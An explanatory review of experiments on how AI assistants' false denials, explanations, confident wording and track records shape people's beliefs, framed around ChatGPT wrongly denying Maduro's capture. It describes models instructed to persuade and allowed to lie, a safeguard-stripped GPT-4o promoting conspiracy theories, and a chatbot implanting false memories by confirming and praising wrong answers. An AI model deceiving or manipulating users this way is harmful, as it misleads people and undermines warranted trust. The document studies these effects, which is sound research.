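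He and colleagues also found that abstention can change trust in a headline. When a chatbot called a headline "Unverifiable", trust in false headlines fell by 0.49 and 0.66 points in the two studies. Trust in true ones fell by 0.63 in the first but rose by 0.19 in the second. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, "unsure" answers raised belief in two false headlines. The wording may explain some of the difference. ChatGPT 3.5 tended to describe the event as possible and explain what information it lacked, whereas "Unverifiable" sounds like a defect in the headline.

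On average, though, the newer chatbots helped people, while the older one had not. He and colleagues offer three likely reasons: their chatbots could search and were set up for fact-checking, their headlines were all recent, and people could ask questions instead of reading a screenshot. A more accurate assistant misleads people less often, but the results don't suggest that each mistake does less harm.

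### Adding reasons to a wrong denial

ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture and also explained to users why they might be confused. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an explanation adds to the effect of a wrong answer.

The 1,192 US participants each rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their ratings. Roughly half judged news headlines and the others judged trivia. Some saw only a label, such as "This is FALSE", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. About half the feedback was deliberately wrong. The researchers generated several explanations for each statement and kept only those that passed their checks, so the results apply to fairly polished explanations.

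For true headlines, a wrong label without an explanation lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. For false headlines, the wrong label raised belief by 0.71 points, and the explanation raised it by another 0.32. These estimates compare wrong feedback with correct feedback, not with what people believed beforehand, so they can't be compared directly with those of He and colleagues. The regression also includes interaction terms. If the figures for true headlines are those terms, the actual falls are closer to 1 point and 0.4 points. On either reading, the label alone accounts for about 70% of the total effect. Most of the harm from "That didn't happen" would then come from the denial itself, and the reasons given for it would make the harm somewhat worse.

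Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest that novelty and emotional content may be responsible. A simpler possibility is that many people were already leaning toward the correct rating, so honest explanations could not change their ratings much.

Participants who described themselves as knowledgeable about a headline's topic benefited more from correct labels but were no better at resisting wrong ones. With deceptive explanations, they were even more likely to believe false headlines. However, these self-descriptions measure what people thought they knew. Someone who feels well informed about Venezuela may not have heard about the raid, and is in a very different position from someone who watched it on television.

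When a deceptive explanation from the AI system didn't logically support its conclusion, people believed false headlines less than when it did. The flaw made no significant difference to their belief in true headlines that the system denied. Learning to spot bad arguments may therefore help more against fabrications than against false denials.

The paper mislabels one of its trivia examples. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the reply that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so the reply is a correct denial. This mistake doesn't affect the results above, which come from the headlines.

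Averages like these hide people who move away from the AI's answer. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants did so in 19.3% of trials, most often when they had misunderstood which side the AI was taking. A denial such as "That didn't happen" is harder to misread in this way.

### Contradicting what someone saw

People usually know the events in headlines only from reports. An assistant's denial might have less effect on someone who saw the event, but suggestion can also alter memories.

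*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 200 people watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery. One group then answered questions from a supposed police chatbot. Five of its 25 questions were misleading. For example, it asked whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. If the participant said yes, the chatbot confirmed the answer, elaborated on it and praised the person's attention to detail.

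Afterwards, people in this group reported false memories on 36.4% of the five misleading points. The rate was 26.8% with a chatbot that asked the same questions without commenting on the answers, 21.6% with a written questionnaire, and 10.8% among people who had met no misleading questions. (The paper sometimes describes 36.4% as a share of users, but it is the average number of false memories, 1.82, divided by five.)

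A week later, the chatbot group's rate was almost the same, at 36.8%. The rate in the group that had seen no misleading questions had risen to 20.4%, presumably through ordinary forgetting, so the gap had narrowed from about 26 points to 16. But the chatbot group was still more confident in its false memories.

The chatbot's questions and praise seem to have caused the problem, not the fact that a machine was asking. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, witnesses who gave a first account to a chatbot were more accurate and invented fewer details in a later interview than a control group. They did about as well as witnesses who had first spoken to a person.

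Chan and colleagues' chatbot added details to people's memories, which is closer to fabrication than to false denial. A participant who hadn't noticed how the robbers arrived had no memory to contradict the suggestion that they came by car. If the chatbot had told her that there was no weapon, it would have been contradicting something she had probably watched closely. The experiment doesn't show whether she would have trusted what she saw or decided that she had misread a blurry video.

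Researchers have warned that AI systems could make users doubt their own memories, but they have not measured this effect. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that a system with detailed logs of past conversations could do this because the logs look like objective evidence. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a set of safety tests for AI companions, classifies denying a user's accurate memories as manipulation. In one scenario, a distressed woman asks the companion to confirm a conversation she remembers. The test records the model's reply but not its effect on users. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) comes closer to testing direct contradiction, because the assistant always argued against the participant's first answer on the final trials. However, the questions had known correct answers and were not about events the participant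 had witnessed.

No published experiment seems to have made an assistant flatly deny something that participants had just seen, clearly remembered or uploaded themselves. So there is no good estimate of how often people give in when they know the assistant is wrong.

### Does a correction undo the effect?

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI system instructed to argue for or against it. The first of four studies had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points.

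The people the AI had persuaded to believe more strongly then learned that it had misled them, and had a second conversation in which it rebutted its own false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below where it had started. With ordinary GPT-4o, belief fell by 15.4 points, also to below its starting level. One participant was 49% sure at the start that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, 99% sure after the first conversation, and 10% sure after the second.

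The final study used newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points, and corrections again reversed the effect. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and argued against them instead.

The correction was close to a best case. It came within minutes, addressed each false claim and included a plain admission that the AI had misled the person. Before the correction, participants had little reason to suspect a problem. In the first study, trust in AI rose slightly more among people it had argued into a conspiracy theory than among people it had argued out of one.

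Less thorough corrections can leave people partly influenced by misinformation. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had people read an article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. In the second of two experiments, with 620 participants, the article contained invented experts and statistics. Some readers then saw a 77-word note explaining that fact-checkers had found the arguments misleading. The note reduced the article's influence, but these readers still agreed with its position more than people who had never read it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

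Only readers who had also been warned beforehand about AI's errors ended up statistically indistinguishable from people who hadn't read the article. Even this is weak evidence that the article's influence had gone, since a small remaining effect could easily have gone undetected.

The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look. Costello and colleagues corrected the specific claims each person had read and measured belief in one theory. Spearing and colleagues used a short general note that didn't answer every argument, and measured agreement with broader economic opinions. A reader can accept that a professor in an article was invented and still feel that its argument had some merit.

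A warning may help people resist errors about events they remember. In *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, an experiment without AI, participants watched videos and then read an account that contained errors. Warning them that such accounts can be wrong and telling them to rely only on their own memory made them less likely to endorse the errors in a recognition test.

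There is less evidence on how long any of these changes last. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports experiments run in the days after the July 2024 attempt on Trump's life and the killing of Charlie Kirk. Conversations with a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories about these events. One to two months later, some analyses, but not others, found that participants also believed less in different conspiracy theories. An assistant's denials can change how people understand very recent news, and the effect may last, which is good only if the denials are correct.

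The corrections in these experiments removed people's belief in something false. Correcting a false denial means persuading someone that something is real, and nobody seems to have tested how well that works or how much a delay matters. A false denial of a simple claim such as "Maduro was captured" might be easy to correct, because one clear report can settle the matter and there is no long argument to rebut. But outside the laboratory, the report usually comes hours or days later, and from a news outlet instead of the assistant. If the denial came with reasons to distrust the news, as ChatGPT's did, the user may not believe the report.

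## How does confident wording affect trust?

Most readers would take ChatGPT's answer "That didn't happen" as confident even without a phrase such as "certainly" or "without doubt", because people who have doubts usually mention them. If a neighbour says that the chemist is shut on Sundays, her listener assumes she knows, because she would probably have said "I think" if she were guessing. This inference fails with an assistant that produces the same plain sentences whether or not it is likely to be right. The evidence comes from experiments on AI answers in general, none of which tested denials.

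### How people read a plain statement

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, had 25 people play a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin. The questions were about little-known capital cities, such as the capital of Palau. Players saw only the opening words of Marvin's reply, for example "I'm certain it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. Because the answer was hidden, they had to decide mostly from the wording.

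Players relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when it sounded certain, and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when it sounded unsure. They also relied on it nearly 90% of the time when it used plain openings such as "The answer is..."

The models of the time also used plain wording by default. The same team gave 284 exam questions to nine models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When the prompt didn't ask for reasoning or a level of certainty, 5% of the answers contained any expression of confidence or doubt. Prompts that asked for these expressions produced more of them, but 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong.

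If an assistant words nearly all its answers plainly, the plain wording of a denial is almost no evidence that the denial is correct. The players treated it as strong evidence because it would be strong evidence coming from a careful person.

Training may encourage assistants to answer without hedging. Developers often train assistants with a reward model, a program that scores answers according to what human raters preferred. Zhou and colleagues tested a publicly available reward model on questions about capitals. It gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, answers expressing certainty 0.82, and hedged answers −1.86. The human ratings behind it showed a much smaller bias against hedging, with hedges appearing in 5.0% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.5% of those they chose.

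These models are old, but recent work finds similar problems. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ulmer and colleagues in which models favoured decisive answers and seldom hedged. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) reports a preregistered study in which current models were still more confident than accurate on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones.

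### What the model's probabilities show and users miss

A model can assign a low probability to an answer and still state it without hedging. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this uncertainty users detect. Each of the 301 US participants saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered short trivia questions.

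In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations, which typically began by stating the answer plainly. The readers' confidence matched the models' accuracy much less well than the models' own probabilities did, a difference called the calibration gap. Their estimates of GPT-3.5's accuracy were off by about 29 percentage points on average. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic did no better.

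Participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's probability was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' explanations therefore conveyed little of the information in their probabilities about which answers were likely to be wrong.

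The size of the overestimate may differ for everyday questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. A user who expected the models to be as accurate as they are on ordinary questions would have overestimated their accuracy on these.

In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that varied in wording and length. They were most confident when the explanation said "I am sure", less confident when it said "I am somewhat sure", and least confident when it said "I am not sure". Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at recognising right answers. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third kind gave only the answer and a statement of certainty.

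A false denial that comes with reasons, like ChatGPT's, could therefore be more persuasive partly because it is longer. Danry and colleagues found that wrong labels were more persuasive when they came with reasons, and part of that difference may be due to the amount of text, whatever its quality.

Steyvers and colleagues also conjecture that explanations sound so sure because a language model generates text one piece at a time and, once it has produced an answer, tends to continue with text that fits it. This would account quite well for the reasons ChatGPT gave, since an explanation of the user's mistake follows a denial of the raid much more naturally than an admission that the raid may have happened.

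Even wording that matched a model's confidence would not expose every false denial. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what probability ChatGPT assigned to its denial of Maduro's capture. It may have been high, because so much of its training text described Maduro as president. If so, the flat wording accurately conveyed the model's misplaced confidence.

### Strong wording in different languages

Speakers of some languages hedge more often than speakers of others, so the same wording may not have the same effect in every language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models on 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages. The prompt contained ten example answers with expressions of certainty or doubt, and the models had to include such an expression in their own answers.

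GPT-4o followed some habits of human speakers. In Mandarin, 80% of its expressions were strong, meaning close to absolute certainty, compared with 53% in German and 42% in English. In Japanese, 59% were weak, such as the equivalent of "I think". Across all five languages, about 15% of its strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the larger Llama model and 49% for the smaller one.

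The team then recruited 45 bilingual people each for French, German and Japanese. Each person played the trivia game with 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language, again without seeing the answers. The team left out Mandarin because the models produced too few weak expressions in it.

| Language | GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | How often people relied on strong wording | Estimated chance of relying on a wrong answer |
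|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11% | 66% | 7% |
| French | 16% | 55% | 9% |
| German | 15% | 62% | 10% |
| Japanese | 15% | 79% | 12% |

The last column is the product of the previous two, so it applies only to strongly worded answers. The calculation assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often, which is reasonable when they can't see the correct answer.

GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, but this didn't protect users, because participants were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. "I think" is a weaker sign of doubt where it is a routine way to phrase a statement. An assistant that translated a hedged English denial word for word could therefore sound more certain to a Japanese reader than its developer intended.

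Rathi and colleagues also found that people relied on plain statements even more than on strong ones. This supports the earlier result from Marvin, although reliance on strong wording in English was 66% in Rathi's study and nearly 90% in the earlier one. The rate evidently depends on who takes part and which phrases they see.

GPT-4o's uneven use of the required format weakens the comparison between languages. It produced an expression in that format for only 29% of the English questions and 23% of the Mandarin ones, but 89% of the French ones, and the analysis excludes the rest. The English and French figures may therefore come from different kinds of question. The low English rate also suggests that GPT-4o has a strong tendency to give plain answers, since it often did so even with ten examples in the prompt.

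### When the stated confidence is wrong

An assistant could state its confidence separately from its answer, as a label or a percentage. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested labels with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. Participants chose one of five answers to each puzzle, saw advice from a supposed AI system, and could then change their answer. The researchers had scripted the advice, which was right for 10 of the puzzles, and labelled the system as highly, moderately or slightly confident in each piece.

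For 8 puzzles, the label suited the advice because the system was highly confident and right or slightly confident and wrong. For 7, it was misleading because the system was highly confident and wrong or slightly confident and right. The other 5 had the moderate label. Advice with a suitable label raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points, while advice with a misleading label raised it by 2, an increase that could be due to chance.

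Misleading confidence labels caused both over-reliance and under-reliance. People who started with the right answer were more likely to give it up when wrong advice came with high confidence. Those who started with a wrong answer usually kept it when right advice came with low confidence.

Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the labels were misleading, because they rated well-labelled advice as slightly more useful. But the results could also occur if people simply follow confident advice and ignore hesitant advice. They would then do well when the labels are suitable and badly when they are not, without noticing any difference. The over-reliance scores fit this simpler account but can't test it, because all the wrong advice with a misleading label was also highly confident.

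The puzzles also came in the same order for everyone, with the same advice and label attached to each, so some of the 18-point difference could come from the puzzles themselves. The suitable labels were more informative than real calibration would be, because "slightly confident" always meant the advice was wrong, whereas some of a well-calibrated assistant's hesitant answers are right.

### Do people notice, and does telling them help?

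Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people notice miscalibration. In their first experiment, 126 people judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They made a first guess, saw an AI system's suggestion and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The system was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

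After ten practice photographs, participants said whether they thought the system was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 26% of those with the overconfident system and 29% of those with the underconfident one answered correctly. Most thought the confidence was about right. This is unsurprising, because nobody had told them which answers were correct, and ten photographs are too few to detect a 10-point error reliably even with that information.

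The second experiment had another 126 people. During practice, they learned whether their system was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and received feedback on each answer and on overall accuracy. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated system now described it correctly. Everyone then judged 30 more photographs without feedback:

| Average stated confidence (actual accuracy 70%) | Advice adopted, not told | Advice adopted, told | Gain in accuracy, not told | Gain in accuracy, told |
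|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 45% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% | 57% | 59% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 70% | 46% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

People who knew that their system was overconfident adopted its advice 46% of the time instead of 70%. They followed less of the wrong advice but also rejected more of the correct advice, so their accuracy hardly improved. People who knew that their system was underconfident didn't change their behaviour much, though they had good reason to rely on it more.

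Li and colleagues also found that people who knew about the miscalibration trusted the system's predictions less, even though the predictions were just as accurate as before. Someone who knows that a system overstates its confidence by 10 points can, in principle, subtract 10 from every score, but participants seem to have treated the flaw as a sign that the whole system was poor.

The way people learned about the overconfidence may have added to their suspicion. The notice gave the example of a system that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, which is twice the real gap. The experiment also combined the notice with two kinds of feedback, so it can't show which of these made people more suspicious. A notice with the actual figures might have worked better.

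This result suggests that a general statement such as "this assistant is often too sure of itself" could make people reject correct denials as well as false ones. A user who had read it might keep believing a hoax that the assistant had correctly identified.

### The costs of too little confidence

Making assistants sound less sure does not always help. In the photograph experiment, a system that understated its confidence by 10 points did at least as much harm as one that overstated it by 10. When people weren't told about the miscalibration, they gained 5.4 points less accuracy from the underconfident system than from the well-calibrated one, and 4.7 points less from the overconfident one. People using the underconfident system ignored correct suggestions because the confidence scores looked low.

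Zhou and colleagues compared the two errors in longer versions of the trivia game, with 50 rounds and feedback after each. In one version, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. In another, it gave five hesitant right answers. Its wording was reliable in the other rounds. During the unreliable part, players made the right choice 76% of the time with the overconfident Marvin and 66% with the underconfident one. Afterwards, players with the underconfident Marvin recovered to 98%, while those with the overconfident one reached 86%.

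Underconfidence did more damage at first, but the damage from overconfidence lasted longer. Each version had only 25 players, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring 20% to exclude people who weren't trying, so the exact figures are uncertain.

People also seem to like confident advice. In the puzzle experiment, they rated advice labeled high-confidence as more useful than advice labeled low-confidence (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). A company that adjusts its assistant based on user ratings could easily end up removing hedges that users need.

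The two errors probably have different consequences for denials. Someone who reads a hesitant but correct denial, such as "I'm not sure, but I don't think this recall happened", may spend ten minutes confirming it, while someone who reads a flat false denial of a real recall may not check at all. The puzzle and photograph experiments don't measure this difference, because participants had to choose a final answer and couldn't look it up. When Zhou and colleagues gave players that option, most took it after a hesitant answer, but they only had to click and didn't have to do the search.

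When a user can't check an AI assistant's answer in time, a correct denial that sounds too hesitant to believe could do as much harm as a confident false one. For example, the user might have to decide at once whether a message about a missing child is a hoax.

### Words or numbers?

Researchers, and in principle users, can compare an assistant's numerical confidence estimates with its actual accuracy. It is much harder to tell whether "I don't believe that happened" was too confident.

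Verbal expressions of confidence are often ambiguous. In the first trivia game, people differed widely in whether they relied on moderate phrases such as "I believe it's..." The phrase "I don't believe that happened" is also ambiguous in another way, because it can express mild doubt or be a polite way to contradict someone.

People don't always interpret numbers the same way either. Fregosi and colleagues chose labels partly because one earlier study had treated 75% as high confidence and another had treated it as medium. A percentage also looks precise even when it has no sound basis. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Harsha and colleagues, 2023), models stated an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. A false denial followed by "94% confident" would be worse than the denial alone because it would appear to rest on a measurement.

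*U-Lens* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in long answers, argues that verbal expressions are especially prominent in conversations with assistants because users already ask questions and interpret answers in words. This seems right, and it means adding a number doesn't remove the effect of the wording. "That didn't happen (confidence: 60%)" gives the reader two conflicting signals. None of the four main experiments tested which signal people would follow.

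The experiments also don't directly compare the two forms. The numbers in the photograph task and the labels in the puzzles both changed what people did, but the tasks, participants and sizes of the errors differed.

### From puzzles to conversations

The trivia, puzzle and photograph experiments isolated the effect of confidence by removing most of the context a conversation provides. A user who asks an assistant about the Maduro raid sees the denial itself, may have read the news, and can reply. The trivia players' willingness to accept an answer they couldn't see about the capital of Palau is therefore a better guide to how people respond when they have only heard a rumour of the raid than when they have watched it on television.

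Earlier parts of a conversation can also change how people read a phrase. *Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of trivia game, with 50 people in each experiment. Players relied less on a moderately confident phrase when the system usually sounded very sure than when it usually sounded unsure. By the same logic, a flat denial might seem especially trustworthy from an assistant that often hedged. Friendly greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" made the system seem much warmer but raised reliance by less than 2% on average.

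Multiple-choice experiments may understate how much an honest expression of doubt would help when an assistant denies a fact. When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, participants were better at recognising doubtful answers but no better at answering the questions themselves, because they lacked the knowledge to choose among the other options. A denial has only one alternative, that the thing is real, so a user who learns that the denial is doubtful can return to her own evidence without working out a new answer.

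Records of real conversations would avoid the artificial set-up, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that these records show what users type next and omit most of their beliefs and later decisions.

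## Do people learn from experience when to trust an assistant?

Someone who asks ChatGPT about a news event has usually asked it many other questions before. If it often got those wrong, they may have learned to doubt its next answer, however confident it sounds. Most studies of AI persuasion can't show whether this happens, because they introduce people to a system they have never used. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones and colleagues tested it with four preregistered experiments. The AI advisers in these experiments argued for right or wrong answers to quiz questions and never denied that something existed, so the results are evidence about wrong AI answers in general.

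### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 questions, each with two possible answers, and rated how sure they were from 0% to 100%. The questions covered physics, probability, logic and general facts, and many had surprising answers. One was about which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward (it moves forward). In a trial run, 90 students got 47% of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing.

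Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes per question. The adviser argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. Afterwards the participant answered the question again, and in some experiments then saw the right answer.

The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record on two questions the participant had confidently answered correctly and two she had confidently answered wrongly. An always-right adviser supported her right answers and disputed her mistakes, while an always-wrong adviser did the reverse. A half-right adviser argued for two right answers and two wrong ones. Every adviser agreed with her twice and disagreed twice, so she couldn't judge it by how often it took her side. In the fifth conversation, every adviser disagreed with her, and the main outcome was how often participants switched to its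 answer.

In the first experiment, GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, advised 123 psychology students. It was told to persuade them and allowed to lie. The fifth question was one the student had been especially unsure about, and the model argued for the right answer about half the time. Every student saw the right answer after each conversation.

In the fifth conversation, 95% of students switched if the adviser had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. The students did learn from the adviser's record, but 61% is high for an adviser they had just seen make four mistakes in a row. The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, because the students were so unsure of their first answers.

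Students also tended to follow an adviser with a good record when it was wrong. Of the 24 students whose adviser had been right in every earlier conversation but argued for a wrong answer in the fifth, 96% switched to that answer. Across all three groups, the conversations raised students' average confidence in their fifth answer from 21% to 76% but did not improve accuracy, which went from 51% to 47%.

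### What happens without feedback

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students, but these students never saw the right answers. Without that feedback, the adviser's record made no difference. The always-wrong adviser persuaded 89% of students and the always-right one persuaded 90%.

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also made the adviser's task harder. The fifth question was now the one each student had been most confidently right about, with an average confidence of 95%, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. This is closer to a false denial, because the adviser contradicts something true that the student already believes. Half the students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer.

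| Experiment | Feedback | Switched to an always-right adviser | Switched to an always-wrong adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: conversation, unsure students | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2: conversation, unsure students | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3: conversation, confident students | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3: conversation, confident students | No | 38% | 48% |
| 3: hint, confident students | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| 3: hint, confident students | No | 19% | 16% |

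Without feedback, roughly four in ten students gave up a right answer they had felt almost certain about, whatever the adviser's record. The difference between 48% and 38% could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that errors made an adviser more persuasive.

Conversations persuaded 42% of students overall and hints persuaded 17%. But a good record made hints more persuasive too, and the experiment found no reliable evidence that it helped conversations more. Students may have learned only that the adviser's answer was a good or bad clue, without forming anything like a relationship with it. The results for hints probably apply better to a bare "That didn't happen". ChatGPT's answer about Maduro gave reasons and allowed a reply, so it falls somewhere between a hint and a conversation.

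Students without feedback resisted some of the false arguments. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, the always-right adviser persuaded 83% and the always-wrong one 53%. Yet the students who had often resisted were no more wary in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that they felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

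The study's design may also explain part of this. A student without feedback saw an adviser agree with two of her confident answers and dispute two others, whether the adviser was always right or always wrong. She could tell the two kinds of adviser apart only by the quality of their arguments. In ordinary use, an assistant's rate of agreement varies, and people seem to pay attention to it. Lu and Yin, in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people's reliance on a model depended on how often it agreed with them on tasks they felt confident about.

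Users can usefully test an assistant by whether it agrees with them only if their confident beliefs are mostly true. In the four experiments by Jones and colleagues, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Someone who watched the raid on Caracas on television is much better placed to judge ChatGPT's denial, because she can check it against her own knowledge.

### When a good record does harm

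In the third experiment, feedback reduced the share of students who followed the always-wrong adviser from 48% to 21%. It also raised the share who followed the adviser that had always been right from 38% to 67%, which did harm because that adviser was wrong in the fifth conversation.

Those students had a sensible reason to switch. A common rule of thumb for judging a short record is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so an adviser that has been right four times out of four can be expected to be right about five times in six. If a student's confident answers are right only 55% of the time, then by Bayes' rule she has about a 20% chance of being right when this adviser contradicts her. A person who has good grounds for being 99% sure should still be about 95% sure after the same contradiction.

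Users of real assistants are often in the same position as the students whose adviser was always right. Most of the answers they check are correct, so they learn to trust the assistant, which makes them more likely to believe its occasional false denials. A user who learns only how often the assistant is right overall will trust it just as much about this morning's news.

### AI advisers and human advisers

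The fourth experiment recruited adults online and compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. All 263 people who received advice also received feedback. Across all conversations, including those where the adviser agreed with them from the start, people ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%.

A perfect record made people more likely to follow an AI adviser but had no clear effect for human advisers. In the fifth conversation, 90% of people switched to the AI's answer when it had always been right, compared with 55% when it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

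These results don't show that people prefer machines to human experts. The human advisers also had to argue for assigned answers, which contradicted their own first answers 48% of the time, and many knew little about the subject. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Their typical message had 56 characters, compared with 237 for GPT-5. The researchers didn't tell people which kind of adviser they had. People with an AI adviser recognised it as AI 94% of the time, but those with a human adviser did no better than guessing. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to the advisers' arguments more than how they respond to the labels "human" and "AI".

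Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is easier to lose than to gain. In its first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with. With a perfect record, it persuaded 90%, an increase that could be due to chance. But in a further comparison that better accounted for how often the adviser was arguing for the truth, the rate rose from 74% to 90%. So people may also gain some trust, although they start with so much that there is little room for more.

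### Mistaken or misleading?

After the first experiment, students rated their adviser on scales from 1 to 7. They noticed the errors. The always-wrong adviser scored 5.6 for how often it was incorrect, and the always-right one scored 3.0. For the always-wrong adviser, students rated the likelihood that it had made errors or had bad information at 5.7, and the likelihood that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer at 5.9.

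The wrong positions all came from the researchers' instructions, but the students could not tell this from honest error because both would produce the same wrong answers. Students rated the two explanations on separate scales, so they could also believe both.

When someone discovers a false denial, how much she should distrust the assistant depends on the cause. If the assistant lacked recent data, she has reason to doubt it about recent events but can still trust it about the Battle of Waterloo. If a company had set it up to mislead people about Venezuela, she should doubt it about much more. The users who accused Meta of hiding information about the attempt on Trump's life assumed the denial was deliberate. Jones and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, in which people treat deliberate misleading as an innocent error and aren't cautious enough.

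People can also notice that an adviser is unreliable and still rely on it. Students rated their likelihood of following the always-wrong adviser in real life at only 2.5 out of 7, but 61% had just followed its advice. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of what users say about such errors, similarly found that some participants who claimed to verify everything a language model produced also accepted its summaries uncritically.

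Several features of the experiments limit how far these percentages apply to everyday use. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 were instructed to persuade and never change position, while an ordinary assistant may back down when a user objects. The questions were difficult, and participants earned no money for right answers and were not allowed to look anything up. The first three experiments, the only ones that tested what happens without feedback, used students at one American university. Students could also reason about a question such as the one about a balloon in a car, but a user can't work out by reasoning alone whether a minor novelist existed.

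### The betting game

An earlier experiment found that a few mistakes can damage trust for a long time. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, showed people 60 questions, each with an answer and a percentage confidence from a simulated AI system. The questions were about invented things, so nobody could know the answers or look them up. For each question, participants judged whether the system was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned the outcome.

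For one group, the system was right about 70% of the time and was usually more confident when it was right. A second group had the same system, but its answers to questions 11 to 15 were all wrong and were given with 70% to 100% confidence. The second group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the first. The gap persisted over the last 20 questions, when the average bets were 5.3 and 6.8 cents. By then both groups judged the answers about equally well, with 90% and 92% correct, so the mistakes had a more lasting effect on how much people would risk than on their judgement. A single confident mistake had no reliable effect.

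A low bet means that the participant was unsure whether to believe the answer, since someone who felt certain that the system was wrong could bet 10 cents on that. The bets are therefore not quite a measure of trust, although Dhuliawala and colleagues treat them as one. Some lasting caution was also reasonable, because nobody told participants that the run of confident mistakes had ended.

The betting game's result is compatible with the finding that an always-wrong adviser can stay as persuasive as an always-right one. The game always revealed the outcome, so players could tell that the five confident answers were wrong. When Jones and colleagues also revealed outcomes in their first experiment, the always-wrong adviser lost influence too. It persuaded 56% of the students it disagreed with in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. Both studies found that people lose trust when they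 find out about errors, but only the later one tested what happens when they don't find out.

The studies differ more in how persuasive the advice remained. After four exposed errors, only 6% of students followed the hint, while 21% followed an adviser who could argue. The system in the betting game gave only an answer and a number, so it was more like the hints than the conversations.

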